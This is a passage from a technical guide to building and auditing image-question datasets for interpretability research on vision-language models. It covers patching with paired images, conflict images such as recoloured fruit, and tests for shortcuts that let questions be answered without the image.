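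**Matching photographs** avoids editing flaws but gives the least control. To build SVO-Probes, Hendricks and Nematzadeh (*Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, 2021) searched the web separately for each combination of subject, verb and object. They kept a photograph if at least two of three annotators agreed that it showed all three elements, and 58% of photographs passed. The photographs of the puppy and the goat are therefore unrelated, even though their labels differ in only one word.

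Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that differences in background matter little, because image encoders recognise objects against many backgrounds. That is reasonable for recognition, but a patch copies everything that differs at the chosen positions. If the goat stands on a hillside, the hillside may also make the model more likely to answer "goat". Pairing each puppy photograph with several goat photographs that have different backgrounds would show whether the result depends on the background.

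For any of these methods, the builder also has to decide what kind of change to make. *CompoSET* (2026), a collection of synthetic pairs that people reviewed one by one, distinguishes modifications from swaps. If an image shows a red cube beside a blue ball, a modification could make the cube green, and a model could then notice the change just by detecting green. A swap would make the cube blue and the ball red. The swapped image contains the same colours and shapes as the original, so the model has to work out which colour belongs to which shape. *CompoSET* tests whether models match images to captions, so an experimenter would have to add questions to use it for patching.

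### Practical constraints

Even a well-made pair may not suit a patching experiment. Four conditions matter most:

- **Single-token answers.** The measures above compare probabilities for the next token, but a model may split "baseball bat" into two. Salazar and colleagues used the first token of such labels, which would fail for "baseball bat" against "baseball glove". Models also split words differently, so *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* checks separately for each model which examples qualify.
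- **Aligned token positions.** Identical questions align the text automatically. Image tokens correspond to places in the picture, so a cube that only changes colour occupies the same tokens in both runs. If it moves, copying the tokens at its new place adds a second cube and leaves the first where it was. The experimenter then has to patch both places, or the whole image.
- **Equal image size.** Some models, including the Qwen-VL family, turn larger pictures into more tokens, so two sizes give sequences that don't line up. Models that crop pictures to a square may cut off an object near the edge. Inspecting the pictures after preprocessing reveals both problems.
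- **Correct answers to both members.** If the model calls the blue cube "red", its run on that picture contains no clear "blue" to copy. Salazar and colleagues therefore kept only pairs that the model answered correctly on both sides.

### The bias from keeping only correct pairs

Keeping only the pairs in which the model gets both members right makes the results easier to interpret, but those pairs may not represent the whole dataset. Suppose a model uses one mechanism for large objects and another for small ones, and the dataset has equal numbers of each. If the model gets both members right in 90% of the pairs with large objects and 30% of those with small ones, large objects make up 75% of the pairs that remain. An experimenter who studied only those pairs would overestimate how often the model uses the first mechanism.

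The filter can also select for things other than vision. Golovanevsky and colleagues used only samples that BLIP answered correctly. BLIP got only 16.1% of the SVO-Probes questions right, although choosing at random between the two options would have given about 50%. The scoring required an exact match, including capitalization and verb form, so many of BLIP's errors were probably errors of wording. Comparing the model's probabilities for the two permitted answers would have avoided discarding these samples.

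Weak models cause the opposite problem, because some pairs pass the filter by luck. LLaVA 1.5 scored 28.5% on Salazar and colleagues' drawings of spatial relations, where chance is 25%. If a model guessed randomly among four options, one pair in 16 would pass. Researchers who searched for a circuit using those pairs would be looking for a skill the model may not have, so any report of the results should include the pair accuracy before filtering.

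Comparisons between models need similar care. When Salazar and colleagues tested recognition in photographs, 61 pairs qualified for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, 73 for the 8-billion version and 56 for the 32-billion one. A difference between these models could come from the pairs rather than the models' mechanisms. Repeating the analysis on only the pairs that all the models answered correctly rules this out, but those pairs are an even easier set.

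An experimenter can estimate how serious the bias is by comparing the kept and discarded pairs for object size, clutter and type of answer. If small objects are under-represented, giving more weight to the remaining pairs that contain them can restore the original proportions. But weighting can't reveal the mechanism behind the wrong answers. Pairs with one right and one wrong answer are a good place to look for it, because the model answers the same question correctly on a very similar picture.

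## Using images that contradict what the model knows

When a model gets one image in a pair wrong, it may have misread the picture or answered without using it. Knowledge-conflict images, which contradict common knowledge, help distinguish these cases. Asked for the colour of a blue banana, a model that relies on the picture should answer "blue", and one that relies on memory should answer "yellow". An answer of "green" matches neither, which suggests that the model misread the picture. With an ordinary banana, the model should answer "yellow" either way, so its answer doesn't show whether it used the picture.

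When an image contradicts what a model knows, guessing from that knowledge is less accurate than guessing at random. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* replaced pictures with captions that named the object, then asked Qwen3-VL-32B which of six directions the object was facing. Random guessing would score 16.7%. The model scored 42.1% when the original picture showed a common direction and 2.7% when it showed a rare one.

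If a dataset contains only oddly coloured bananas, a model finetuned on it can learn to avoid "yellow". When there are only two answer options, that is enough to find the right one without using the image. Including the ordinary version of each image and scoring the two as a pair prevents this.

The wording of the question also affects whether a model needs the image. A model can answer "What colour is this banana?" from memory without the picture, but for "What colour is this fruit?" it must first recognise the banana, so even an answer from memory can depend on the image. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* used questions that asked about "the animal" without naming it. Blocking the image tokens that decoded to words supporting the remembered answer, such as the animal's name, raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on colours by 15.0 points. Blocking the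 same number of random tokens helped less, so recognising the animal had apparently triggered the memory.

### Visual CounterFact

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, built the dataset that most of this research uses, Visual CounterFact, in four steps:

1. **Choose objects.** They took objects for which at least 30% of people in an older survey had listed a particular colour. GPT-4o suggested typical colours for more objects from two image-classification datasets.
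2. **Find photographs.** They searched the web for each object on a white background, and GPT-4o scored three candidates for colour, correctness and realism. This left 575 objects.
3. **Choose contradictions.** For colour, they drew from the five common colours that LLaVA-NeXT considered least likely for the object, and ruled out close swaps such as red and orange. For size, they paired objects whose estimated real sizes differed at least tenfold.
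4. **Edit the photographs.** A segmentation model outlined the object, and they changed its hue but kept its brightness and saturation. To reverse sizes, they placed one object at 250 pixels beside another at 80, both touching a dashed line so that the difference wouldn't look like distance.

The result was 575 colour pairs and 877 size pairs. Later studies report 469 or 493 colour examples, so anyone using the dataset should state which version they used. The colours in the images contradict the colours LLaVA-NeXT in particular predicts. A researcher studying another model should ask it for each object's usual colour without an image, and drop the objects for which its answer differs from LLaVA-NeXT's.

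The experiments used sight prompts, which are about the picture ("What color is this strawberry?"), and memory prompts, which are about the world ("What color are most strawberries?"). The table shows accuracy on colours as a percentage.

| Model | Sight prompt, ordinary image | Sight prompt, conflict image | Memory prompt, ordinary image | Memory prompt, conflict image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 82.1 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 37.9 |
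| Qwen2-VL | 85.2 | 83.7 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 43.3 |

The models answered questions about the picture almost as accurately when it contradicted what they knew. They made far more errors when asked about the colour of strawberries in general, because they gave the colour in the picture instead.

Golovanevsky and colleagues used the logit lens and saw the remembered answer gain probability in the middle and later layers before the picture's answer overtook it. But a late reversal was typical of only one of the three models. On memory prompts with conflict images, the more probable answer switched in 58% of colour examples for LLaVA-NeXT, 25% for Qwen2-VL and 11% for Janus-Pro.

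They also averaged the difference between the last token's vectors under the two prompts to get a steering vector, which they added to the last token's vector in several layers. On colour questions that the models had got wrong, this changed between 90% and 94% of remembered answers to the picture's answer. Steering the other way worked in 46% to 57% of cases. They calculated the vectors from the same dataset they tested on, so the rates may be lower on new images.

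### The same image under two prompts

Steering can change an answer without revealing which components normally produce it. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, looked for those components in five models from three families, with 3 to 10 billion parameters. They used 467 of the recoloured images and asked what colour the object was "here" or "usually". Accuracy on the "usually" questions fell from 92–96% with ordinary images to 18–56% with recoloured ones.

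The patching experiments keep the image the same and change the question, the reverse of the usual image pair. The model receives a picture of a blue strawberry in both runs, and answers "blue" in the sight run and "red" in the memory run. Lietzow and colleagues copied activations at the last token from each run into the other. They calculated the restoration score from the raw scores for the two colours, and kept only images for which the model answered both prompts correctly.

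Most of the effect built up over 7 to 16 layers in the second half of each network. Copying from the sight run changed half the answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than copying from the memory run did. This suggests that the picture's colour is available first and the remembered colour needs further processing.

To find the attention heads responsible, they gave each head two restoration scores, one per direction, and found the main axis along which the heads varied. Heads more than two standard deviations from the average on this axis made up 2.5% to 4.8% of all heads. These included "promoting" heads (1.6% to 3.8% of all heads), which moved the answer towards that of the run they came from, and some "suppressing" heads, whose removal usually had little effect.

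To test whether the promoting heads are necessary, Lietzow and colleagues zeroed all of their outputs at the last token. They also repeated the search for heads with ordinary image pairs, such as a red and a blue strawberry. The last four columns show the percentage of answers that changed after they removed the heads found by each search.

| Model | Images used | Promoting heads, prompt search | Prompt search: memory answers | Prompt search: sight answers | Image search: memory answers | Image search: sight answers |
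|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73 | 9 of 576 | 84.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 212 | 21 of 784 | 68.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 80 | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 32.1 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 121 | 8 of 208 | 95.9 | 0.8 | 35.7 | 17.4 |
| PaliGemma-10B | 177 | 12 of 672 | 88.7 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 1.8 |

Removing the heads found by the prompt search eliminated most answers from memory and left answers from sight almost intact. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models answer from the picture by default, and that a small set of heads must override this default for them to answer from memory. They take the image search as support, because removing the heads it found changed fewer answers from sight than the main experiment changed answers from memory.

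The table also shows the pattern reversing in the Qwen and LLaVA models, where heads from the image search matter more for sight than for memory. The two runs in the prompt search differ only in the wording of the question, so that search may have found heads that respond to the wording. Across models, 61% of the heads from the image search also appeared in the prompt search, so the two sets are related but not interchangeable. The evidence is strong that remembered answers depend on a sparse set of heads, but weaker that sight needs no comparable set, especially in Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

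Some late heads write the answer directly, and their output pointed to the picture's colour in over 80% of examples. Most of the others seem to direct information without writing a colour. Under the memory prompt, the heads in Qwen and LLaVA moved roughly a fifth of their attention from the image to the text, but those in PaliGemma hardly moved it. Redundancy also differs between models. One head accounts for most of the effect in PaliGemma-3B, while in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for 85.5% of the answers that the whole group changed, no single head could change the answer alone.

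To test beyond colour, Lietzow and colleagues used 42 images from WHOOPS!, a collection of pictures that defy common sense, such as a snowplough clearing sand. They adapted a selection from *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), which had found that the attention heads behind answers based on the image attend to its odd part. A new search recovered most of the promoting heads in every model. Removing the heads it found changed 38% to 59% of answers based on memory and 4% to 14% of answers based on the image. But each model had only 17 to 33 usable images, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant for LLaVA-NeXT.

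### Is the information missing, or does the model fail to use it?

A model that answers "yellow" to a sight prompt about an object recoloured blue may have lost the information about the blue during processing, or kept it without using it in the answer. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) compared these explanations in ten models in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. They measured the distance between each model's internal vectors for the ordinary and recoloured images. In most models, this distance was about the same whether the model answered from the picture or from memory.

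They then copied vectors from the ordinary image's run into the recoloured image's run. Copying all the tokens switched between 60% and 84% of answers to the remembered colour, but this is nearly the same as running the ordinary image. Copying each group of tokens separately is more informative. The image tokens alone switched between 51% and 84% of answers, the question's tokens at most 2%, and the last token at most 1%. At the layers they chose, the colour had apparently not reached the last token yet. Lietzow and colleagues patched only at the last token, so their account covers the late decision but not the earlier processing of the image.

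Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, tested whether a model's image tokens retain the information by reconstructing the picture from them. They took the tokens from the final layer of a frozen model and trained a connecting network and an image generator to reconstruct the input, using only ordinary photographs. They then fed in edited photographs of animals with the wrong number of legs. All three models they tested almost always miscounted the legs, but two people who looked at the reconstructions found the wrong number of legs, as in the input, in 93.4% to 97.8% of them.

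A generator trained on normal animals is unlikely to have added the extra legs itself, so the image tokens must have contained them. But redrawing five legs doesn't require counting them, so a model could preserve the picture's layout without ever working out the number. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* supports this possibility with its finding that Qwen3-VL was also unreliable at counting 8 to 16 plain shapes, for which it had no expected answer to recall. The reconstruction therefore rules out lost pixels as the cause of the counting errors, but not a failure of visual processing. With colour, the model has less left to work out once the hue is present.

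Li and colleagues built WhatIfVis to test how well models control their use of the image. It contains 3,049 conflict images about colour, size, number, weight, and an object's surroundings or period. Each question came with an instruction either to consider only the image or to ignore it. A model got an example right only if it preferred the correct one of two answers under both instructions. Li and colleagues call this pair accuracy, where the pair is two instructions for the same image. As with image pairs, a model that always gives the same answer scores 0%, and one that picks at random scores 25%.

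| Condition, average of six models | Conflict shown in an image | Conflict stated in a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with instructions | 14.7 | 43.4 |
| Steering vector, no instructions | 37.7 | 53.3 |
| Random vector, no instructions | 5.9 | – |
| Finetuned model with instructions | 52.7 | 86.3 |

The original models scored below chance, which means they often gave the same answer under both instructions. They tended to follow the image for colour and size, but memory for number, weight and surroundings, so "vision by default" describes them poorly outside colour and size.

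The models ignored images about as successfully as sentences (68.9% against 69.5%), but followed images much less often (45.7% against 73.9%). The comparison favors text, because a sentence such as "The pencil is heavier than the basketball" states what the model would have to infer from a picture of a balance.

Li and colleagues learned their steering vector instead of averaging differences. They first finetuned the models to follow both instructions, using only questions about surroundings and period, and used patching to find the layers where the choice between image and memory took place. They then trained a direction u, a vector of length 1, and replaced the part of the last token's vector h that lies along it:

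h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

Changing c while keeping the rest of h the same switches the model between following the image and following memory. The direction also worked in the original models, without any instruction. The random vector's low score shows that an arbitrary direction isn't enough, but the low score is unsurprising because nothing else indicated which answer to prefer. A learned direction is good evidence that the choice can be controlled along one line, but it doesn't show that the unmodified model chooses this way.

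### Attributing individual errors

These results describe averages, while a dataset builder may need to know why a model failed on a particular question. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, developed a sequence of checks for ordinary knowledge questions, such as where the insect in a photograph is native to. They first removed every question that any of their four models could answer from a blank white image. For each remaining question, they proceeded as follows:

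1. Ask whether the picture shows the insect by its correct name, then ask about three wrong names of similar things. A model that gets all four right counts as recognising the insect.
2. Ask the original question.
3. If the answer is wrong, ask again with the insect's name in the question. If the model now succeeds, it knew the fact but couldn't reach it from the picture.

The table gives the share of questions with each kind of failure, as a range over the four models.

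| Failure | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't recognise the subject | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Recognises it, but needs the name to answer | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Recognises it, but fails even with the name | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

On these questions, missing knowledge was a more common problem than failed recognition. Vo and colleagues warn that the labels depend on the tests used to assign them and don't establish causes. For example, a model may accept the right name after recognising the insect only roughly. Probes of the model's internal states easily distinguished unknown subjects from deliberately degraded pictures, but scored only 53.5 when separating unknown facts from unreachable ones, against 49.8 for guessing.

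Similar checks would improve a dataset of conflict images. If a model answers "yellow" for a picture of a blue banana, an experimenter could test whether it can identify the banana, name the same blue on a plain square, and give the usual colour of bananas. If it passes all three tests, interference from memory becomes the likely explanation for the error.

Worked examples in the prompt offer another test of what a model can see, because they can change how it answers but can hardly improve its perception. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* reports that sixteen examples raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy by 15.1 points on conflict images and lowered it by 1.6 points on ordinary ones. So the model could see more than its first answers suggested. But the examples may also have taught it to expect oddities, since its accuracy on leg counting rose by 32.6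 points on conflict images and fell by 7.0 points on ordinary ones.

### From conflict to ordinary seeing

A recoloured strawberry on a white background is a rare sight, and a model may react to its strangeness as well as its colour. The prompts are artificial too, because people seldom tell a model to ignore a picture they have just given it. Lietzow and colleagues suggest crossing the two prompts with the two images, which would separate responses to the conflict from responses to the wording. Write E for how much removing a head weakens the right answer. The part specific to conflict under the memory prompt is then

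E(memory, conflict) − E(memory, ordinary) − E(sight, conflict) + E(sight, ordinary)

Suppose the four effects, in this order, are 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The result is 2, so most of the head's effect appears only when the image contradicts memory. If the effects are instead 3, 3, 0.5 and 0.5, the result is 0, and the head just helps answer questions containing "usually".

Findings about one attribute may not carry over to another. In Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' experiments, BLIP-2 gave the picture's answer in 92% of colour examples and 58% of size examples, while Qwen2-VL gave it in 75% and 85%. Size is also a doubtful test, because agreement dropped to between 48% and 54% when they changed "bigger" to "smaller" in the question. This suggests that the models were partly reacting to keywords.

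The most important limit for interpretability is that the components that settle conflicts between image and memory may not be the ones that process the image. Lietzow and colleagues found that the models could still report the picture's colour after the heads from the prompt search were removed, so those heads are not the models' circuit for colour vision. To study colour vision, an experimenter could use image pairs of objects without a typical colour, such as mugs. Running the same search on these pairs and on recoloured strawberries would show which components handle colour in general and which matter only when the image conflicts with memory.

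## Measuring how much can be answered without the image

The questions may still contain non-visual shortcuts whichever images a builder chooses, so they need an audit before anyone uses them to study a model. The quickest tests only withhold part of the input. Slower tests, which train a model on the questions, search a VLM's internal vectors or cover part of each image, can find shortcuts that the quick ones miss.

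### Running the four conditions

The first step is to run the same questions with different parts of the input removed. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical datasets. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of 13 configurations of open models.

| Condition | What the model receives | Accuracy | What a high score would suggest |
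|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text | Image, question, options | 62.6 | The model can do the task |
| Text only | Question, options | 54.0 | The task doesn't need the image |
| Image only | Image, options | 43.8 | The task doesn't need the question |
| Options only | Options | 29.7 | The options give the answer away |

The text-only result is the blind score, so the vision gap here is just 8.7 points. When the model has only the answer options, adding the image raises accuracy by 14.1 points. The image adds less when the model also has the question, which suggests that the image and the question partly supply the same information.

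A high image-only score is a fault if the experiment is about how the model uses the question. In the earlier example of a circle and a square in different colours, a model that answers correctly without being told which shape the question is about must be using a shortcut. A high score can be acceptable in other experiments. If every question is "What colour is the cube?", the model can infer the question from the options, and the picture should supply the answer.

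How to remove the question depends on its format. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, keeps the answer options for multiple-choice questions, asks only for "yes" or "no" on yes/no questions, and gives the model only the image for open-ended questions.

A model can get a high options-only score either by inferring the question from the options or by using the form of the options, such as picking the longest one. *BenchMarker* (2026) helps to separate these causes by also asking the model to guess the missing question. From "Lincoln", "Omaha", "Bellevue" and "Kearney", a model might guess that the question is about the capital of Nebraska and answer from general knowledge. If it picks the right option without being able to guess the question, the form of the options is a more likely cause.

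Experimenters should also break the scores down by type of question. *SurgCheck* (2026) finetuned a model for a test on surgery, then removed the images from the test. The model's score fell only from 79.4 to 72.6 on questions about actions and from 52.6 to 47.8 on questions about their targets, whereas questions that required spatial reasoning still depended on the image. A single average would have hidden this difference, but with separate scores an experimenter could use the spatial questions and leave out the others.

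### Comparing a blind score with chance

A model that guesses at random will rarely score exactly the chance level. For n independent questions with chance level c, about 95% of random guessers score within

c ± 1.96 √(c(1 − c) / n)

With 400 four-option questions, the 95% range for random guessing is 0.25 ± 1.96 √(0.25 × 0.75 / 400), or 0.25 ± 0.042. A score of about 21% to 29% without the image is therefore consistent with guessing.

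A score in this range doesn't rule out a small leak. Suppose the text reveals the answers to 20 of the 400 questions and the model guesses on the other 380. The model would get 20 + 95 = 115 right on average, or 28.75%, still inside the range. With 4,000 questions, the range narrows to between 23.7% and 26.3%, so a leak of the same proportion would put the average score outside it.

If questions have different numbers of options, the chance level is the average of 1/K over all questions, where K is the number of options for each question. A dataset with 200 two-option and 200 four-option questions has a chance level of 37.5%. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) audited six video benchmarks with chance levels from 12.8% to 37.3%. A blind score of 40% would be about 27 points above the lowest of these chance levels but only about 3 points above the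 highest.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but several questions often share an image. If a model correctly guesses the setting of a picture, it may get all the questions about that picture right. Piercy and colleagues dealt with this by repeatedly drawing whole videos at random, along with all their questions, and measuring how much the score varied. Similarly, a model run five times on the same 400 questions has still been tested on only 400 questions.

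Two further baselines help to explain a blind score above chance. One is the score from always giving the most common answer. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* found that many of the scores that held up without images came from constant answers like this. The other is the score of a simple rule that uses the wording of the question and options but no trained model. Such a rule scored 2.9 to 9.7 points above chance on Piercy and colleagues' six benchmarks, and Gemini 3.6 Flash without the video scored an average of 10.8 points above the rule.

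### Choosing the prompt

A blind score also depends on what the model is told about the missing image. Asadi and colleagues compared two ways of asking. In mirage mode, the model gets the usual prompt and question without the image. In guess mode, the prompt also states that the image has been removed and asks for a best guess with a reason.

GPT-5.1 scored lower in guess mode than in mirage mode on all three benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues tried. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it scored higher in mirage mode on 23, higher in guess mode on 5, and the same in both on 2. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that behaves as though it has an image can use hidden patterns in a benchmark that it doesn't use when it has been told to guess. That is possible, but they compared the modes in only one model, and the prompts also differed in whether they asked for a reason. Whatever the explanation,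 many builders look for leaks by telling a model to guess, and this can make a dataset seem safer than it is.

Including the benchmark's name in the prompt also raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on two medical and biological benchmarks, possibly because the model had seen similar questions in training. An audit should therefore use the same prompt as the planned experiment, then try variants that might raise the blind score.

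Refusals can hide a leak. Suppose a model would get half of the questions right from the text alone, but refuses every second question because it has no image. It would score 25%, which is the chance level for four options. With an open model, the auditor can avoid refusals by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers. With a closed model, the auditor has to count refusals separately. Miah did this by using a second language model to judge whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty.

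Strict scoring has a similar effect. On one of Piercy and colleagues' benchmarks, the official scoring program gave a blind run 17.3%, far below the chance level of 37.3%. The program had rejected 562 of 868 answers because the letter was in parentheses. When the researchers allowed parentheses, the same run scored 50.8%.

The auditor must also decide what to put in the image's place:

- **Nothing** is the simplest choice, but it shortens the model's input and may trigger refusals.
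- **A blank image** keeps the image tokens in place, so the text tokens have the same positions as in an ordinary run. This is convenient if the experimenter later compares the model's internal values.
- **Noise** also keeps the image tokens, but it may be unlike anything in the model's training data.
- **An unrelated image** looks normal, but it can suggest a wrong answer of its own. A low score with such an image doesn't show that the text is uninformative.

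The choice between leaving out the visual input and replacing it with a blank one may matter little. When Piercy and colleagues replaced the video with a black screen instead of leaving it out, the blind score changed by at most 4.1 points, sometimes rising and sometimes falling.

### Mirage rates and mirage scores

Asadi and colleagues took two measurements that are easy to confuse. The first, the mirage rate, is the share of replies to questions about a missing image that neither mention that it is missing nor express uncertainty. They measured it with Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories. The questions, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", come without images, so none has a right answer. The average of more than 60% given earlier comes from this test. The rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models when the prompt told them to rely on the visual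 evidence. A high rate is a warning about the model, but it doesn't show that any particular dataset has shortcuts.

The mirage score compares a model's accuracy on a benchmark in mirage mode with its usual accuracy:

Mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

For example, GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% of MMMU-Pro's questions correctly without images (829 of 1,730) and 76.0% with them, so its mirage score is 47.9 / 76.0 = 0.63. MMMU-Pro had already been filtered using earlier language models to remove questions they could answer from text alone, so an audit can evidently go out of date as models improve.

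Asadi and colleagues calculated mirage scores for four frontier models from late 2025 on six benchmarks. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

These figures overstate how much the text gives away, because they include lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random with and without the image has a mirage score of 1, although the text tells it nothing. Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies corrects for this:

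Corrected score = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

With four options, GPT-5.1's corrected score on MMMU-Pro is (47.9 − 25) / (76.0 − 25) = 0.45. The correction made a larger difference in Piercy and colleagues' audit, where Gemini 3.6 Flash kept 51% of its accuracy without the videos but only 29% of its advantage over chance. Chance probably also explains some of the high medical scores, since one of the three medical benchmarks consisted of yes/no questions, for which chance is 50%. Even so, a corrected score of 0.45 is a serious problem for a benchmark that its makers had filtered to remove questions answerable without the image.

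Asadi and colleagues removed the images from 100,000 questions in ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, and finetuned a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on them. On a held-out test, the model beat every frontier VLM in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The language model was released about nine months before the dataset, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

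A high score on this test is therefore no evidence that a model can read X-rays. The model had trained on 100,000 examples of the dataset's questions and answers, which the radiologists presumably had not, so its result doesn't show that it could diagnose patients. The result also shows why an audit should go beyond testing whether existing models can guess the answers, because a model trained on the dataset can learn shortcuts that it didn't have before.

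### Training a blind model on the test set

Many benchmarks have no training set to learn from, so Brown and colleagues train on the test set itself. Their Test-set Stress-Test works as follows:

1. Take the questions and answer options, without the images, and divide them at random into five groups, or folds.
2. Finetune a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on four of the folds, including the correct answers.
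3. Test it on the remaining fold. The score s(x) of a multiple-choice question x is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For questions with numerical answers, s(x) depends on how close the model's answer is.
4. Repeat until each fold has been the held-out one. Every question then has a score from a model that didn't train on it.
5. Average the scores and subtract the average score of the same model before finetuning. The difference is what the model gained by learning the test set's patterns.

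The whole procedure took 36 minutes on one high-end graphics processor for VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about the sizes, numbers and positions of objects in videos of rooms. The table gives the main results. CV-Bench has questions about spatial properties such as depth, and MMStar has questions selected because they need the image.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain | GPT-4o without images |
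|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 | – |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

The last column gives ordinary accuracy, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Together, the columns separate two kinds of shortcut. On MMMU, training added almost nothing, but GPT-4o answered more than half of the multiple-choice questions blind. This suggests knowledge-based shortcuts, which come from pretraining. Blind scores on MMMU also rose with the size of the language model, as expected if larger models know more.

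On VSI-Bench, by contrast, larger language models did no better without visual input, but training on the test set's text helped a great deal, which suggests that the dataset itself contains statistical shortcuts. More than half of the answers to its counting questions are "2". CV-Bench has similar regularities in its depth questions. Books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them, while a bookcase was the closer object in none of the 42 questions that mentioned one.

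The same comparison works for single questions. With some invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Question | Score before training | Score after training | Gain | Likely shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Nebraska? | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 | Knowledge-based |
| Which is closer, the books or the lamp? | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | Statistical |
| Which is closer, the cup or the lamp? | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 | None found |

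Small gains are hard to interpret because they can depend on the metric and vary between runs. On MMMU, the gain is −0.7 when measured by the probability of the correct option, but +5.4 when measured by ordinary accuracy. On CV-Bench, it varied from about 13 to 18 points between runs. The gains on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench are large enough to remain clear despite this uncertainty, but a difference of a few points between two datasets may not be meaningful.

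An interpretability researcher's own tools often learn a test set's patterns, even when the VLM being studied hasn't trained on it. A probe trained on CV-Bench questions could learn that books are usually closer, which would make it look as if the model's vectors contained depth information. Finetuning a VLM so that it performs well enough to study carries the same risk. When Brown and colleagues finetuned a video model on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 without them, so most of the improvement didn't require the videos.

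Questions that share an image should stay in the same fold. Otherwise, the model may answer one question using what it learned from another about the same scene. Keeping scenes together reduced the gain on VSI-Bench only slightly, from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

It is essential to keep both images of a pair in the same fold. If the red cube is in the training folds and the blue cube is in the held-out fold, the model learns to answer "red" and gets the held-out question wrong. Accuracy could then fall below chance and hide a real shortcut elsewhere in the data.

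Brown and colleagues also offer a faster version that shows which cues matter. It replaces the language model with a random forest, a collection of simple decision trees, and gives it hand-written features such as the object's category or the average answer for that category. On questions about object size, the random forest relied almost entirely on the average size of the category, since objects such as dishwashers are all about the same size. The builder then knows what to change, though someone has to write suitable features for each dataset. The features must not use the held-out answers, which the builder can check by shuffling those answers and confirming that the features stay the same.

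### Searching a VLM's vectors for cues

So far, the audit has relied on a model's answers. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, instead looked for cues in a VLM's internal vectors. They were studying whether models recognise questions that their image can't answer, and wanted to know whether datasets for this purpose contain cues that reveal which questions are answerable. Their probes predict whether a question is answerable, whereas those of Ben-Levi and colleagues predict whether a particular answer relied on the image.

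They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B either the question and options without the image, or the image without the question. They recorded the vector at the last token before the model would start to answer, and used it to train a small network to predict whether the full question was answerable. As in the Test-set Stress-Test, they tested only on held-out folds.

| Dataset | Text-only probe | Image-only probe |
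|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD, all questions | 90.2 | 54.4 |
| TUBench, questions about tables | 50.0 | 99.7 |
| VAD-R, He and Chen's own dataset | 48.2 | 47.6 |

The image-only score was high because TUBench made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out some of the cells, so the probe only had to detect blank cells. In MM-UPD, some questions were unanswerable because the right option was missing, and the probe could tell this from the text in 99.8% of cases. A blind test alone would have missed the table problem, because the cue was in the image.

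The scores for VAD-R are close to the 50% expected from guessing, but they are weaker evidence than they look. He and Chen had already used a text-only probe on the same model's vectors to choose which questions to keep, so a low score from a similar probe is unsurprising. The image-only score is more informative because they didn't filter the images this way. The probe also had much less to learn from, with only 300 questions compared with more than 15,000 for MM-UPD.

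To use this method on an ordinary visual dataset, a builder would train the probes to predict the correct answer. If a text-only probe succeeds, the dataset contains a shortcut. An image-only probe's success is harder to interpret, because the probe should succeed if the question is always about the colour of the cube. The image-only probe is more useful when the correct answer depends on both the image and the text, as in the example of the circle and the square.

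These probes can find cues that the model doesn't use when answering, so they test the data more strictly than the model's own blind score does, but they don't show how the model behaves. Their main advantage for interpretability research is that they use the same vectors the experimenter plans to study.

### Covering only the evidence

Removing the whole image shows whether a model needs visual input, but not whether it uses the right part of the image. A model that answers "fire engine" because it recognises the fire station in the background would still pass any test that compares answers with and without the image.

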